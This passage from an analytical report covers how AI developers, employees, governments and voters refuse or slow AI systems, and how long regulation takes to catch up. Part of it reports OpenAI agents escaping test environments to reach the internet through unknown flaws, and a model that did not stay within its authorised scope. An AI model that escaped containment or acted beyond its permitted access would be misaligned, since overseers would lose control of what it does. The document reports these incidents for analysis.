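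OpenAI made a different kind of conditional promise in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

Such a clause might discourage a rival from cutting corners, much as a shop's promise to match any lower price discourages other shops from cutting their prices. If the leader will weaken its own safeguards in response, a rival that is behind would make the race more dangerous without gaining an advantage. But the leader has to be able to see what its rival did. If it wrongly concludes that the rival has weakened its safeguards, it may weaken its own, and the rival may then do the same.

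### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI held back work on its most advanced models three times in 2026, after its agents got into systems they were not supposed to reach.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Cost to OpenAI | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Significant costs and research delays, by its own account | Anthropic paused some of its riskier training; Meta carried on |
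| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A delay to frontier research | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; shelved in September | An upgrade it could have sold | Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns |

The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to isolate its test environments more strictly and extend its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious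 alert is false.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta's approach. Anthropic paused some training and halted outside cybersecurity tests for several weeks, but it probably had enough reason to do so without following OpenAI, because its own models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It had teams of agents try to escape from their test environments, and they succeeded. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.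 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was a different sort of refusal, because the company gave up a product launch. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell.

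According to the model, a company in a close race would do none of this. One explanation is that much of the harm from the accidents fell on OpenAI itself, through investigations and damage to its reputation. Another is that the pauses were short. Eleven days is a small part of the months it takes to develop an AI model, and OpenAI spent them on repairs it would have had to make eventually. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without serious harm to its competitive position, but stopping for a year would give rivals far more time to catch up.

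### The call to pace the frontier

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards a longer slowdown that would give safety research and institutions time to catch up. The other steps were for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic did not commit to either on its own.

Sam Altman agreed with the general aim, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

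The promise about evaluators, the part that OpenAI copied, didn't require anyone to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The release was consistent with its chief executive's earlier arguments. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both thought no single company could slow development without help from regulators. But the release also means that Anthropic has not yet accepted any of the disadvantages of a slower pace, and its sincerity will be easier to judge if a rival ever offers to slow down too.

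### Refusing a customer

A developer may also refuse to let a customer use its model in certain ways, as Anthropic did with the US Defense Department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The defence department's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the department used the model or block forbidden uses. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had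 not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, using a power that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

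On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. By October it said the blacklisting had cost it billions, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

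OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

Two courts have since reached different conclusions about two versions of the designation, each made under a different law. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The department was free to buy its AI from another supplier, but she found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and used a law that did not fit the case.

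The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military work. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The department may therefore bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, though the ruling doesn't affect the rest of the government.

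On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

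The majority's fear has some basis, because outsiders can't easily tell what a developer has trained a model to do, and a developer that objects to a use might train the next version to refuse it. But the California record weakens the argument. Anthropic can't alter a model once the department has installed it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before it is installed. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. If placing limits on a model is enough to make its developer a security risk, nearly every developer could be labeled one.

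Another argument for the department's position is that, in a democracy, elected officials should decide how the military fights. Amodei publicly accepted this. The two sides could have respected that principle by parting ways, and Anthropic would have lost one contract. The government went further and tried to take away Anthropic's other customers. This raised the cost of refusing from about $200 million to billions, which other developers considering a similar refusal will have noticed.

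The refusal also did not necessarily prevent the uses that worried Anthropic. Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. When suppliers are interchangeable, one company's refusal mostly affects which company's model is used.

### When employees refuse

Employees can be harder to replace than suppliers. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a promise not to develop AI for weapons. The staff had changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon found other contractors to do the work. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

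The strongest display of staff power so far came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A developer can't train a frontier model if nearly all its researchers leave at once. The staff used that power to overturn a decision by the board, which was supposed to hold Altman to account. They also had a safe alternative, since Microsoft had offered them jobs.

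A person who resigns alone has much less power. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he gave up money by leaving before his shares in the company had vested. Such a resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the company can hire a replacement and is left with one fewer critic on its staff. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after it became public.

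A developer who signs an open letter, as AI company employees did with *Pacing the Frontier*, gives up less than one who resigns. But managers can ignore a letter if they expect everyone who signed it to keep working. A team with rare skills would be harder to ignore if it said in advance which task it would refuse, and under what conditions. For example, the engineers who run a company's largest training jobs might say they won't start the next one until outside evaluators have seen the safety tests. American labour law protects workers who act together over pay and working conditions, but it may not protect a strike over the danger a product poses to the public.

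Employees may also support a refusal at another company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google signed in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. If researchers at several developers refused the same task, a company could not simply give the work to a rival's staff. This leverage will probably shrink as AI systems do more of the research, for the same reason that automation weakens soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

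### How to make refusing cheaper

The race model suggests several ways to lower the price of refusing, each of which changes a different part of the calculation.

A larger lead raises d, so the leader can take more safety precautions. Protecting a model from theft helps preserve the lead, because a thief can erase a two-year lead in an afternoon. But a company with a secure lead may use it to earn more money or build something more powerful. Anthropic's conditional policy has the same weakness, because someone has to decide that the lead is significant and then use it for safety. A very large lead also concentrates power in one company.

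Developers could also make losing less painful by adopting a *windfall clause*, a promise to share any extraordinary profits from AI. In the model, this lowers enmity, e. If the lead is 0.1, reducing e from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 1. The promise would have to hold even if the winner's shareholders opposed it, and money wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted military superiority.

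Developers could agree to pause together, but competition law makes this risky. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks a lot like such an agreement. It may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would endanger the public. The authorities also have reason to be suspicious when an industry agrees to slow down, because in 1969 the government settled a case accusing carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

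A company may still pause on its own and announce it publicly. Companies can agree on testing methods more safely than on release dates. For a joint pause, they would want Congress to grant an exemption, or a regulator to order the pause and supervise it. The White House Accord has its signatories meet to develop common standards, but voluntary meetings don't protect them if they discuss how fast to develop AI.

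*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, the share of the danger that falls on others, and competition between firms. An agreed pause mainly addresses competition. Even if developers all stopped competing, they could still choose to go faster than the public would want, because other people would bear much of the risk.

A shared legal minimum avoids the antitrust problem and can raise safety above the minimum itself. In the earlier example of two teams with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, safety settled at 0.2. If a regulator forbids both teams to go below 0.8, the team behind can't overtake unless the leader's safety exceeds 0.9, so the leader can choose almost 0.9 and still win. If the rule doesn't cover the team behind, the leader has to drop back to 0.2 to win. If the law still holds the leader to 0.8, the less careful team wins.

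Liability penalizes the developer that doesn't hold back. Suppose a team that cut corners to win had to pay a tenth of the value of winning. Adding that penalty to the original calculation raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4, because overtaking is now less attractive. The penalty has to apply to cutting corners itself, since a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. A court would need evidence of what the company skipped. It would also need some power over the company, as Clearview AI's unpaid fines in Europe show.

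## How public bodies and countries can decline or withdraw a system

Unlike AI developers, hospitals and tax offices that turn down an AI system rarely have to fear a rival overtaking them. Their main difficulty is that a system gets harder to leave the longer they use it. Experienced staff move on, records accumulate in the supplier's format, and managers budget for savings that haven't arrived yet. Refusing is easiest before they sign a contract, but they also know least then about how the system will behave.

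### Four chances to say no

Suppose a city housing office wants an AI system to rank applications for emergency housing, a job that twelve caseworkers do now. Before buying it, the office should measure how often the caseworkers get the ranking wrong, because otherwise it can't tell whether the system does better. One named official, such as the head of housing, needs the authority to turn the purchase down. Tran points out that an advisory panel can't correct anything if its findings never reach the people who control the contract.

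The city also has the most bargaining power before it signs, so that is the time to negotiate the terms for leaving. It needs access to the system's logs, its own records in a format another supplier can read, and several months of continued service while it moves. It should also be able to end the contract if the system does harm. Without such a term, a supplier whose software ranks people as promised may not have broken the contract, even if the ranking pushes disabled applicants down the list.

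The second chance to decline comes with a pilot, in which the caseworkers and the system rank the same applications separately. The city should write down beforehand what result would end the pilot, since the managers who proposed the system will be tempted to call any result promising. For the same reason, Tran would not let the supplier or the sponsor be the only judge. Even a fair pilot can miss rare errors. If the system makes a serious mistake with one applicant in 500, a pilot of 300 applications has a 55 percent chance of containing no such mistake.

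By the time the contract comes up for renewal, eight of the twelve caseworkers may have left, and the supplier can raise its price almost to what it would cost the city to replace them. The city can limit this dependence by keeping a few caseworkers who rank a sample of applications by hand every month, which would keep them in practice and catch some of the system's errors. The office could also run without the system for one week a year to test whether it still can. It also helps if the contract lapses unless the head of housing approves its renewal, because someone then has to make a case for continuing.

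If the system harms someone, the official must be able to suspend it the same day. She may not need to abandon it permanently. Tran lists milder options, such as modifying the system, replacing one component or returning to a simpler process while the service continues. The office also has to find the other people the system ranked wrongly, which is impossible without logs. If applicants don't know that software ranked them, few will complain, and the office may never learn of the harm.

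Nobody knows how many public bodies could do all this. Tran's review compared the United States, China and France, using 72 references and indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The IMF's AI preparedness index for 2023 scores the United States at 0.77, China at 0.64 and France at 0.70. The index covers areas such as digital infrastructure and regulation, but a ministry in a high-scoring country may still be unable to leave its supplier. Such indicators measure resources and formal institutions, and Tran found few records that follow a challenge through to a correction or an exit. Tran may have missed some because the review's sources were chosen by judgement and were mainly in English.

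Tran proposes five conditions for an institution to change course. It must recognise and keep relevant knowledge, pass it on to other institutions, protect people who raise a challenge, give someone the authority to correct the problem, and preserve a workable alternative. An Australian scandal provides unusually good evidence of what happens when some of these conditions are not met, because a public inquiry with legal powers obtained more than 958,000 documents about it.

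### Robodebt

Australian law bases many social security benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated method, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had earned too much for the benefits they received. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the system compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what the person had declared. If the two amounts differed and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, often a year, and the government demanded repayment for any fortnight in which the average was too high.

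A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, and then claim a benefit for the rest of the year while earning nothing. Averaging her income over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have failed to report A$13,000 while on the benefit. Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for six months before claiming a student benefit. The error was predictable because about 53 percent of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

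Before Robodebt, officials had used averaging only in limited circumstances. They had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand and asked employers for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes for earnings five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would reply online.

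The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that some of the people the government pursued went without food or took their own lives.

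Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services designed and ran it, while Social Services set the policy on benefits. Officials, lawyers and tribunal members raised doubts about the scheme's legality almost from the start.

| When | The warning | What happened next | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Social Services' lawyers and policy staff doubted that averaging fitted the law | The legal advice did not reach Human Services | Knowledge passing between institutions |
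| February–March 2015 | A briefing told ministers that the law would have to change | The Cabinet proposal left out averaging and said no new law was necessary | Accurate information for the people deciding |
| January–April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme after a public outcry | Officials misled his office, and he found that the scheme followed the law | Reliable evidence and a firm independent check |
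| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members had set aside several debts based on averaging | Human Services corrected those cases and kept using the method | A route from single cases to a decision on the whole scheme |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said the method was not permissible | Social Services never had the advice finalised or acted on it | Willingness to act |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November | — |

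The early warnings about robodebt were specific. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes an email from David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, who called the proposal "flawed" because the law required income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight. Cameron Brown, a former director there, testified that the legal advice was as definitive as any he had seen, according to SBS. Human Services didn't have that advice, but it knew the main point, because it had told ministers in its own briefing that Social Services thought the law would have to change. The Cabinet proposal a few weeks later left out that view.

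The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

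Human Services paused the online system in January 2017, when newspapers were reporting many wrong debts. This was probably the best opportunity to end it. But the Ombudsman reported in April that the system followed the law, and ministers then used his report to answer critics. A mistaken finding like this can do more damage than having no review, because it discourages other people from investigating.

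The department also avoided a ruling that might have ended the scheme. When a recipient, Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, although it also took steps to consult the Solicitor-General. The next case, Amato's, produced a court declaration against the method.

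The department running Robodebt could have gone back to reviewing files by hand at any point, but it would have had to give up most of the promised savings. Asking Parliament to change the law would have drawn attention to what the scheme did. Spotting the flaw in the arithmetic didn't require technical expertise, because anyone who had worked irregular shifts could have seen it. People with the power to stop the scheme either didn't get the evidence or, by August 2018, had it and carried on.

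Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal with these failures. The Commission recommended that ministers see any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law, and that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they haven't. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman and that a public body be able to audit automated decisions. The Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and responses to the Ombudsman. These measures make legal advice harder to hide, but they can't ensure that it is sound. In 2017, for example, a Social Services lawyer wrote an opinion supporting averaging that cited no law.

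### Voters and data centres

Most people have no say in which AI systems a company trains, but some can vote on whether it may build a data centre nearby. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 40 results in favour of new limits or requirements. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than elected officials initiated more than half of the measures.

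Many of these measures were narrower than outright bans, though some headlines described them all as bans. A common type capped a site's electricity demand at 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary data centres but excludes the huge ones used for AI. Others paused approvals for 180 days or required voters' consent to large projects. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six outright bans. It also describes a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on any centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters reverse it.

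These communities met the conditions for refusing unusually well. They had legal authority, the facts about power and water were fairly easy to understand, and they could manage without the building because it didn't exist yet. By refusing, they mainly gave up jobs and tax revenue. Refusing is harder once construction has begun, and state law often protects approved projects.

A limit on building data centres doesn't control what developers train or how anyone uses the resulting systems. A company that can't build in one Ohio town may build in another state or rent computers abroad, and an AI system may still assess the loan application of a resident who voted against the data centre. If enough places refused, a shortage of sites and electricity could slow AI development, but it would slow careful and careless developers alike. Owners of existing data centres might benefit from having fewer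 new competitors.

Many voters were worried about their electricity bills rather than AI itself. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. If such a law worked, some of the opposition might disappear without AI becoming any safer.

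### Countries that depend on foreign AI

A national government can ban a model, but it may rely on the model's supplier, or the supplier's government, for much else that they could withhold in a dispute. Installed chips would keep working at least until they needed replacing, but a foreign company can cut off a cloud service or an online model within hours. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners in June 2026, a ministry abroad that had just moved a service to Fable 5 would have lost it overnight.

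The US government also controls many of the chips. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped. On 16 November it issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Renting is therefore a poor fallback for a country that fears losing access to chips, because the same government may be able to block both sales and rentals.

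A country of five million people might run its hospitals, schools and tax office on one American company's cloud. If the country's regulator ordered the company to withdraw a dangerous model, the company might comply, or it might stop offering other products there. The American government might also threaten tariffs. The regulator would then have to weigh the harm from the model against the possible loss of unrelated services. The European Union can be firmer because its market is too valuable for most companies to leave.

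Using different suppliers for different services would reduce the damage from a dispute with any one of them. A country could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and keep it on its own computers. Nobody can withdraw that copy remotely, but it will become outdated and the country will need staff who can run it. Building a domestic AI industry is more ambitious, but Tran notes that a model hosted at home may still depend on foreign chips, software tools or updates. A government that has spent billions on a domestic AI company may also find that company harder to refuse than a foreign one, a conflict that has come up in European crisis exercises.

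### Technologies that people held back

A country might be more willing to refuse a system if it expected others to do the same. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that restraint has been more common than people think. They often assume that somebody will always develop a useful technology, and they tend to overlook restraint because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists examples of restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), including human cloning, geoengineering and some uses of nuclear power. One of her cases shows that restraint can also do harm. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

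Human germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit, is one of the clearer cases of declining a technology. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier after 2012, and in 2015 Chinese researchers reported editing human embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, scientists at an international summit in Washington, organised by the American, British and Chinese science academies, declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique for pregnancies until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. Congress separately barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would use it in pregnancies.

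In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permitted it.

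The restraint has largely held, although nobody was good at detecting violations. Several foreign scientists knew about He's plans and did not stop him, and the public learned of the births only afterwards. The restraint held partly because few people had much to gain from breaking it. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead, and armies have no interest in edited soldiers who would take twenty years to grow up. The main objection to using such cases as evidence about AI is that AI already earns developers billions and governments value it for intelligence and war. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing, so the restraint may soon face a harder commercial test.

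Nuclear weapons are a better comparison in this respect, because their military value is enormous. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and several other countries gave up programmes before building any. But nine countries kept theirs, and many of those that went without had an ally's protection. This history casts doubt on the idea that every valuable technology is inevitable, but gives little reason to expect rivals to refuse one together without a deliberate arrangement.

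### What a joint refusal would need

Rival states would first have to agree on exactly what they were refusing, such as training runs above a certain size or AI systems that do AI research without supervision. Each would need enough control over its own companies to carry out the agreement, and a way to detect cheating before it gave the other side a dangerous lead. They would also have to decide in advance how to respond to a violation. Otherwise the injured side might have to choose between doing nothing and abandoning the whole agreement.

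The success of some earlier agreements depended on verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors didn't have to learn everything that went on inside the factory to confirm that it wasn't shipping banned missiles. An AI agreement would need roughly this kind of verification.

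Training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to detect than a gene-editing laboratory. But the same data centre can run a hospital's chatbot and train a forbidden model, so inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were doing. Suppose two countries declare 50 data centres each, and inspectors visit ten in each country at random every year. If one declared centre cheats in a way that a visit would reveal, inspectors have a 20 percent chance of catching it within a year and about a 49 percent chance within three. These visits would never catch an undeclared centre, so finding one would take satellite images, electricity records or reliable records of where the chips went.

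No such count exists yet. Lau and her colleagues report that American officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had smuggled restricted chips to China. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Better algorithms also weaken limits based on computing power, because they let developers do more with less of it.

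The United States and China are still far from negotiating any of this. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, a Chinese company's agent accidentally got into an American power company's network. But the two governments announced no limit on training and no inspections, and Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

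## How far capability moves before a rule takes effect

Even a government that is willing to refuse an AI system may act too late, because models keep improving while officials decide. *Response lag* is the time from a new capability or incident to when an institution's measure takes effect. It has four stages: noticing the problem, deciding what to do, enacting the decision to give it legal force, and applying, which is the wait until people must comply.

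### A slow response and a fast one

The European Union's AI Act has an unusually well-documented timetable, with dates published in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Step | Date | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 31 |
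| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 |
| Rules begin for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 |

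The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act* records that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a section on general-purpose AI in its position of 6 December 2022. This was six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though work on the text had begun earlier. Officials had therefore noticed the issue by that date at the latest. Deciding on the rules took another 12 months, enacting them took 8, and applying them took 24. The last 24 of those 44 months came after the Act became law, so a quicker parliament would not have shortened that period.

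For the last 12 months, developers had duties that the European Commission could not enforce. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says its AI Office still used the year to collect information from developers and discuss how they assessed risks. Most of the relevant companies also signed a code of practice.

The high-risk rules cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Its preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready and the authorities that check compliance were in place.

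The European Commission had first proposed linking the start of these rules to the availability of standards or other support. That would have prevented the same problem from recurring, but companies would have had no fixed date to plan for, and anyone who wanted a later start would have had a reason to slow the standards down. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Long waits are common elsewhere too. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, starts in 2028.

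The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 came much faster, arriving three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress had passed the export control law in 2018, so the department did not have to wait for new legislation, and Anthropic could comply by switching the models off. But the letter covered only one company's models, and its legal basis was doubtful.

### What a delay costs

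If a capability doubles every D months and a response takes L months, the capability grows during the response by a factor of

2^(L/D).

L/D is the number of doublings that fit into the delay. An 18-month delay holds 4.5 doublings of four months each, which multiplies the starting value by 2^4.5, or about 23.

Researchers most often track capability this way using METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may take more or less time.

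Three estimates of D are in circulation:

- About 7 months is METR's long-run figure, covering models from 2019 to 2025.
- About 4 months comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which calculated 4.2 months for METR's horizon at an 80 percent success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives roughly four months.
- METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found 89 days for models since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, so 89 days may be slightly too fast.

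| Delay | Example | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | The letter to Anthropic | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.02 times |
| 12 months | EU duties on general-purpose models without enforcement | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 18 months | The delay in the draft SAFE AI Act | 6 times | 23 times | 71 times |
| 24 months | The AI Act's entry into force to enforcement for general-purpose models | 11 times | 64 times | 296 times |

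Suppose a legislature passes a law when the best model has a one-hour horizon, and the law takes effect 18 months later. By then the horizon would be six hours on the slowest estimate, about three working days on the middle one, and nearly two working weeks on the fastest. A rule that made sense for a model needing instructions every hour might not suit one that works unsupervised for a week.

These figures assume that growth continues at a steady pace, which it may not. But growth over the past three years was not far from the middle estimate. METR measured a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. The horizon grew at least 270-fold in 36 months, doubling every four and a half months or faster. At the end of that period, the Commission was still five months from being able to enforce its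 rules on general-purpose models.

A model's time horizon is better evidence of how much work it can do before a person checks it than of how dangerous it is, so a horizon 23 times as long doesn't make a model 23 times as dangerous. Reconciling a company's accounts may take a person forty hours without endangering anyone, while giving a useful hint about making a pathogen may take five minutes. Danger also depends on who can use the model, what its safeguards block and what tools it can use.

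METR's current test also has too few tasks longer than 16 hours, so METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. It described its June estimates as not robust. The Mythos Preview figure is therefore only a lower bound, and the test can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down. A regulator that had written METR's horizon into a rule would now need a new measure.

### Other ways a rule goes out of date

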